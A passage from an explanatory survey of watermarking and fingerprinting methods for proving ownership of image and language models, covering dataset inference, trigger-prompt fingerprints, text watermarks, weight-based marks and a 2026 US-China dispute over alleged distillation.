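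The method in *NWaaS* (2025) leaves the protected model unchanged and reads a mark from its ordinary outputs. The paper covers models that produce images from text, noise or other images. Of 12 copies made by extraction, 10 passed verification. This is promising, but with so few copies, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate is wide, from about 52% to 98%.

The evidence on false matches is weaker. The paper measures how closely the extracted mark correlates with the original and reports a score of 0.458 for an independently trained model. It says this firmly rules out false positives, but one model is too few to show that, especially as the scheme adds nothing to the protected model that would distinguish it from others trained on similar data.

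### Tests that embed nothing

Training data can serve as evidence without a watermark. A network usually treats the examples it trained on a little differently from similar examples it didn't train on. In dataset inference, the owner of a classifier measures how much images must be altered to change the suspect model's answer. If the private training images consistently need more alteration than comparable images outside the training set, the suspect model probably learned from them, directly or through the owner's model. A copy can inherit this pattern because it learns the original's boundaries between classes.

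Dataset inference has the usual advantages of a fingerprint, but similar data can leave similar traces. Jiang and colleagues, citing Shao and colleagues, report in the ArmSSL paper that a version for encoders had a high false-positive rate on suspect models trained independently on similar data. Dataset inference is also open to the false accusations described earlier, so an owner still needs a dated commitment and tests on independent models.

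A 2026 method for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, uses the same kind of trace. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Membership is Ownership*, have the owner keep part of the training data secret as an evidence set, such as 5,000 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. (This is a third Jiang.) To test a suspect model, the verifier adds noise to each image x and asks the model to estimate the original, x̂. The error is

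e = ‖x − x̂‖² / (H × W × C)

where H, W and C are the image's height, width and number of colour channels. The verifier repeats this with 50 randomly chosen levels of noise and takes the 25th percentile of the errors as the image's score. Diffusion models tend to reconstruct images from their training data more accurately than others, so a low score suggests that the model trained on that image.

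A single low score is weak evidence because some images are easy to reconstruct. The verifier therefore sets a threshold for each image, using a predictor trained on similar images outside the training set. It then counts how many images in the evidence set score below their thresholds. If the thresholds wrongly flag 1% of unseen images, an unrelated model should produce about 50 low scores out of 5,000. Ninety low scores would bring the probability of a chance result below one in a million, the level that Jiang, Xiong and colleagues require. The suspect model's scores must also differ clearly from those of unrelated public models.

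The comparison with public models matters because the 5,000 scores are not independent. A model that is better at removing noise could have lower errors on every image, and under the binomial formula this would look like overwhelming evidence. Running the suspect model on similar images that nobody has used for training would be a useful further control. If it does equally well on those, its low errors come from better noise removal rather than memorization.

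The method is also not designed for copies trained on a model's answers. It requires the weights of both models, and its threat model covers stolen weights that the thief has altered by fine-tuning, pruning or quantisation. The threat model excludes networks retrained from scratch and treats distillation as a boundary case. A copy trained only on images that the original generated is not trained on the evidence set itself, so it may retain little information about that set.

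Even a clear result shows only that the suspect's training drew on the owner's data. It does not establish ownership of the model, because someone who stole the data but never used the model could produce the same result.

### When such a model counts as a copy

Researchers disagree on whether a network trained on another network's answers is a copy. Liu and colleagues count it as a stolen model, alongside exact copies. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues treat it as a borderline case under their definition. *NWaaS* considers this kind of extraction feasible only if the new model approximates the original's function and costs less to train than a model built without the original's answers.

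Those two conditions are a sensible start because they describe what the copier gains, but a watermark can't establish either one. Suppose a developer collects training images and labels from the web, and 2% of the labels turn out to be outputs of another company's model that a customer has published. The new model may learn enough of DAWN's false answers to pass a strict test. Calling it a copy would be misleading, even though the match is genuine.

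A better test of copying would combine the mark with two other kinds of evidence. One is how much of the suspect model's training data came from the owner's model, which a court could establish from the developer's records. The other is how often the two models agree on ordinary inputs, especially where both are wrong, compared with how often independent models of similar accuracy agree with the owner's model. A network trained mainly on the answers of the owner's model should share many more of its mistakes than an independent network would.

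A model trained on another model's answers can carry the mark legitimately. Companies distil their own models to make them cheaper to run, and an owner may license customers to do the same. An owner who intends to rely on a mark that survives extraction should therefore state in the service's terms whether customers may train on the model's answers, and keep a record of which customers accepted those terms.

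## Marking large language models

Most of the schemes so far mark classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. A language model writes its answer token by token, from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and may answer the same prompt differently each time. The large number of possible answers helps the owner, because an unmarked model is very unlikely to give a rare reply by chance. But a host can change the model's answers without changing its weights, for instance by adding a system prompt, which is text with instructions that the model reads before each user's message.

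Honest users also alter language models often, and can destroy a fragile mark without knowing it was there. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) count almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face and identify four common changes: fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning and merging. Merging combines the weights of several related models, often by averaging them, and needs no training data. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 40,000 public merged models.

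An owner who has a suspect model's weights could measure their distance from the original's. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this method on Llama 2 7B and rejected it, although ten of the eleven models derived from Llama 2 were closer to it than any of the three unrelated models were. The exception was Llemma, a derivative for mathematics, at a distance of 189, compared with 115 to 145 for the unrelated models. Direct comparison therefore often works, but it can miss a heavily retrained copy, and an owner who can only query the suspect model cannot use it.

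### Secret prompts with set replies

The 2024 paper adapts the trigger set to text. The method is a watermark, although the paper's title calls it fingerprinting. The owner writes ten prompts, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens followed by the word "FINGERPRINT", and pairs them all with the same reply, the Japanese word for "hedgehog". The owner then fine-tunes the model on these pairs and 50 ordinary instructions, which took under a minute for a model with 13 billion weights.

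The researchers marked 11 models and fine-tuned them on other data, producing 51 altered copies. Each model's copies still gave the set reply to an average of between 32% and 78% of the prompts, depending on the model. Wording the prompts as a dialogue worked better. In a further test with 12 copies, 11 gave the set reply to every prompt and the other gave it to 75% of them.

Another version of the scheme scored 100% on all 11 models. It changes only the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and adds a small component that the owner keeps private. To check a suspect model, the owner puts its embedding table into their own published model, attaches the private component and sends the prompts. This check requires access to the suspect model's weights but uses only the embedding table, so the perfect score mainly shows that fine-tuning left that table largely intact.

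An unmarked model would hardly ever answer "hedgehog" in Japanese, but marked models sometimes gave this reply to prompts that only resembled the secret ones. The rate was below 1% in ten of the 12 copies but 19.6% and 35.7% in the other two. Such high rates would make the mark easier for a thief to discover. Because the secret prompts share one reply, the ten matches are not independent, which is also a weakness of a shared trigger label.

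*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses natural-looking prompts, each with a different reply. Suppose the model's most likely next tokens after a prompt have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 12%, 5%, 4% and 2%. The first three add up to more than 80%, so the owner skips them and picks one of the next three at random. The reply is unusual but sensible, and teaching the model this reply disturbs its other answers less than teaching it a random word would.

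As with random trigger labels, the owner's random choice limits false matches: any unrelated model has at most a one in three chance of giving the chosen token. For M prompts and at least m matches, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues bound the false-match rate by

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²)

With 1,024 prompts, 426 matches (42%) are enough to bring the chance that an unmarked model would match as often below one in a million. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions, a marked Llama 3.1 8B still gave 77% of the replies it had been trained to give. With 8,192 prompts, the threshold is 36%, and the model kept over 60% of the replies.

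The team embedded as many as 24,576 prompts without a significant loss in performance. Having many prompts makes up for those revealed in each test and helps against customers who combine their copies. In a simulation with 2,048 copies, the owner gave each copy a random 24% of the prompts. When three customers colluded, the owner could almost always identify at least one of them, as long as there were more than 2,048 prompts in total.

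### A signal spread over many replies

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) replaces the set replies with a content mark that appears only when the model writes in a chosen domain, such as French. The mark is a red-green watermark, which uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens at each step, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. The owner trains the model to imitate this bias in the chosen domain and to leave its other answers unchanged.

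To check a suspect, the owner sends 1,000 ordinary French prompts, joins the replies and counts the green tokens. Apart from a correction for dependence between tokens, the test score is

Z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/n)

where g is the share of green tokens in the replies, γ is the share expected without a mark, and n is the number of tokens. If γ is 25% and the replies contain 200,000 tokens, a green share of just 25.5% gives a score of about 5.2. Chance would produce a score that high about once in eight million tests. A very weak mark can therefore still identify a model if the owner collects enough text.

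The team compared this mark with the two earlier schemes and ran each check five times on altered copies of three models. The table shows the share of checks that found the mark in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Change | Instructional Fingerprinting | Scalable Fingerprinting | French watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt naming the host company | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 100% | 20% | 100% |
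| Half the weights pruned | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All weights fine-tuned on Alpaca | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| All weights fine-tuned on Dolly (15,000 instructions) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The French watermark also passed every other test in the comparison, including fine-tuning on French conversations. This is good evidence that a signal spread over many replies lasts longer than memorised answers. But the team that ran the comparison designed one of the three schemes, and its main results do not cover merging. The zeros for Scalable Fingerprinting also conflict with the 77% survival its developers measured after fine-tuning on Alpaca. This may be because the developers marked a base model, while the comparison used models already trained to follow instructions.

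The French mark depends on secrecy too. A host who knew the mark was in French could refuse to answer in French, but would lose French-speaking customers. A host who studies a scheme can also design attacks for its particular weaknesses. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) did this for ten recent schemes and defeated the ownership check in all ten, while keeping the models useful.

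Other tests of set replies have mixed results. *CTCC* (2025) proposes a trigger spread over several turns of a conversation. In its tests, an earlier mark called HashChain failed even when the marked model made up 80% of a merged model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) presents a way to generate the marked weights from a text prompt. Most of its marked models kept the mark after fine-tuning on two datasets, and the mark also survived quantisation.

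Fingerprints have a broader shared benchmark, LeaFBench. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes it as covering 149 models, spanning seven base models and 13 kinds of change, including merging and distillation. To test a watermark the same way, a developer would have to mark the base models first and then repeat the changes. The existing 149 models could still help measure false matches, although they represent only seven families.

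### Marks in a transformer's weights

An owner can identify a model from its answers if it gives a set reply or carries a signal that appears only in French. An owner who can read the suspect model's weights can instead use the many ways of rewriting a transformer (the design behind most language models) without changing what it computes.

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, give each customer a differently rewritten copy. One of their rewrites uses the attention layers, where the model compares tokens by multiplying "queries" by "keys". If the owner multiplies the query weights W_Q by an invertible matrix P and makes the opposite change to the key weights W_K, the two changes cancel:

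(W_Q P)(W_K (Pᵀ)⁻¹)ᵀ = W_Q P P⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Many models also encode each token's position by rotating the queries and keys, which restricts the choice of P. The other rewrites apply the familiar reordering and scaling to neurons, attention heads and layers.

To encode a message by reordering, the owner prepares 256 possible orders for each block of the network. Choosing one of them stores eight bits, or one byte, so a model with 32 layers and two blocks per layer can carry 64 bytes. To read the message, the owner applies all 256 orders to the original weights of each block and checks which result is closest to the suspect model's weights.

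An unrelated model has a 1 in 256 chance of matching each byte. It would match eight or more of the 64 about twice in ten billion attempts, or twice in 100 million if the owner compares it with 100 customers' messages. The marks did far better than that:

- **Fine-tuning:** all the bytes survived, although the team fine-tuned only one model.
- **Pruning half the weights:** all the bytes survived.
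- **Quantising to three bits:** a quick reading of the reordering mark recovered 72% of the bytes, and a full reading, which takes about 20 minutes, recovered them all.

Embedding requires no training. Reordering a model with 70 billion weights took 37 seconds on ordinary processors. Rounding errors changed fewer than 2% of the model's predicted tokens.

The mark identifies a particular customer's copy only if the customer doesn't know the method. Anyone who knows it can apply a new set of rewrites with no downside. Fernandez and colleagues point out that the owner could still recognise the model as a copy, but not tell who leaked it. Averaging two customers' copies would combine neurons with different functions, which would probably ruin the merged model. That discourages collusion, but it also makes the scheme a poor choice for customers who need to merge their models.

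*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) instead builds its mark on the product of queries and keys, because these rewrites leave that product unchanged.

### Random noise that marks the text

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, also change the weights, but they want to recognise the model's text rather than the model. The owner adds a little random noise ξ, with standard deviation σ, to one layer. To test a text y written in answer to a prompt x, the owner computes

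ψ = ⟨ξ, ∇ log p(y|x)⟩ / (σ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖)

The gradient ∇ log p(y|x) shows how a small change to each weight in that layer would affect the probability of the text. The marked model tends to produce text that the noise made more likely, so the gradient and the noise tend to point the same way.

Suppose the layer had only two weights, with σ = 0.01, noise of (0.01, −0.02) and a gradient of (3, −4). The score would be 0.11 / (0.01 × 5) = 2.2, and a score at least this high would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. This probability is correct for any text written without knowledge of the noise, because the owner drew the noise at random. Real layers have millions of weights, and longer texts give stronger evidence.

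The noise did little measurable harm. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.1% with the mark and 63.0% without it, a gap that could be due to chance, and two other models scored slightly higher with the mark. Testing 1,000 tokens took under a second but required the owner's model as well as the noise. For Llama, the test kept much of its power to detect the mark even after random edits to half the tokens.

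### How long text marks last in open models

When a company publishes a model's weights, users control how it picks each token, so a content mark has to be in the weights. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested GaussMark and several other such marks against the four common changes. Most survived some of them, but the team concluded that "no watermark is truly durable".

Scharff and colleagues tried to make a red-green mark survive merging. During training, they repeatedly simulate a merge between the marked weights θ and the unmarked original θ₀:

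θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

They draw α at random each time, measure how well the merged model reproduces the watermark, and adjust θ to improve that result. The marked model thus learns a change that still works when a merge dilutes it.

Before any changes to Llama 3.1 8B, a test that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts detected the mark in about 98% of single passages from the model. After fine-tuning, detection fell to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning data and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. For one common merging method, the new training raised detection in merged models by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary watermark training. Merging two fine-tuned copies produced a model with a stronger mark than either copy. A plausible reason is that both copies share the same mark, but each round of fine-tuning damages it differently.

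These figures look much worse than the French watermark's perfect scores because they measure how often a single passage is recognised, not whether a model can be identified. A test that recognises 30% of passages is of little use to a teacher with one essay, but an owner who wants to identify a model can collect 100 passages from it. If the passages are independent and the 1% false-positive rate is accurate, an unmarked model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing nine or more flagged passages, while the marked model would produce about 30.

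### Marks that pass to a new model

Content marks can also spread through training data. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Gu and others in which a "student" model learns from a watermarked "teacher" through ordinary next-token training on the teacher's text. Because the teacher favours green tokens, the student learns to favour them too, and the original detector works on the student's text.

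Gu's team did this on purpose to put a watermark into a model's weights, but a company that distils someone else's model could do it by accident. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues called this effect radioactivity in their 2024 paper, *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. A mark in the student's output suggests that its training data included marked text from the teacher, even if the two models share no weights.

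The signal becomes weaker as the share of marked text falls. If d is the student's excess of green tokens, the formula for Z gives the number of tokens that the owner needs to bring the false-match rate below one in a million:

n ≈ 4.75² × γ(1 − γ) / d²

| Excess of green tokens (γ = 25%) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | About 11,000 |
| 0.5 points | About 170,000 |
| 0.1 points | About 4.2 million |

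Collecting even four million tokens is easy if the student's weights are public. But with an excess that small, the main danger is a slight bias in the test rather than chance. For example, common phrases may happen to contain many green tokens. Unmarked models would show the same bias, so the owner needs to test several of them for comparison. The copier can also weaken the signal by paraphrasing the text before training on it.

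A match also can't reveal whether the student's developer queried the marked model or collected its text from the web.

### The "watermarks" in Chinese models

On 21 July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on Fox Business that the government was finding "watermarks of our US large language models on many of the Chinese models". According to The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*, he called this unacceptable and said officials would look at it in the coming days. MeriTalk, a US government technology news site, reported that the administration would investigate whether Chinese companies had stolen or distilled American models.

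Bessent did not name a model, describe a mark or give a test result, so outsiders could not check his remarks. Other officials had made similar accusations without mentioning watermarks. In April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, signed a memo stating that the government had information about foreign efforts to distil American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

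Bessent wrote later that week that sanctions and trade restrictions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Much of the dispute concerned Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. According to now Finance's *AI丨美將調查華涉蒸餾美模型 貝桑:或制裁中國*, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said the model's gains came from original work on its architecture, not distillation.

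China's Ministry of Commerce also denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated its statement in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

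In September, several US agencies issued a joint advisory on distillation. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, written for the state-run newspaper Global Times, that the Chinese ministry called the US allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures. Neither government's statements establish whether anyone found a watermark.

What a real match would mean depends on the kind of mark.

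| What a tester might find | What it would suggest | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Set replies to secret prompts, or a mark in the weights | The Chinese model descends from an American model's weights | The developer started from an openly published American model, as its licence allowed |
| A statistical mark in the model's text | The developer trained on text from a marked American model | The text was already on the web |
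| A model that gives an American assistant's name as its own | Some of its training data came from that assistant or mentioned it | The text was already on the web |

The last of these is not a watermark, though an official might loosely call it one. Only the statistical mark fits an accusation of distillation well, and only if the American company was marking its text when the Chinese developer collected it. This is possible, since Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues note that companies have deployed such marks in large production systems, but Bessent did not say whether it had happened.

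To check the accusation, an outsider would need:

1. **The names and versions of both models.** "Many of the Chinese models" is too vague to test.
2. **The kind of mark, and a commitment to its key that predates the Chinese model.**
3. **A full verification report.** For a language model, this should also give the prompts and the amount of text.
4. **Results for comparison models.** These should include models older than the mark and recent models from other countries that trained on similar web pages.
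5. **Evidence of how the developer got the text.** Account records showing millions of systematic queries would support a claim of deliberate distillation in a way that a watermark cannot.

The comparison models matter most. Suppose 25.5% of a Chinese model's tokens are green, where 25% would be normal. Over 200,000 tokens, that is very strong evidence of a mark. But if a European model trained only on web pages scores 25.4%, both models carry the mark, and the Chinese model's score gives little reason to accuse its developer of querying the American model.

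Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the tester wouldn't need their cooperation. Protecting the key is harder, but the American company could entrust it to a laboratory that both sides accept.
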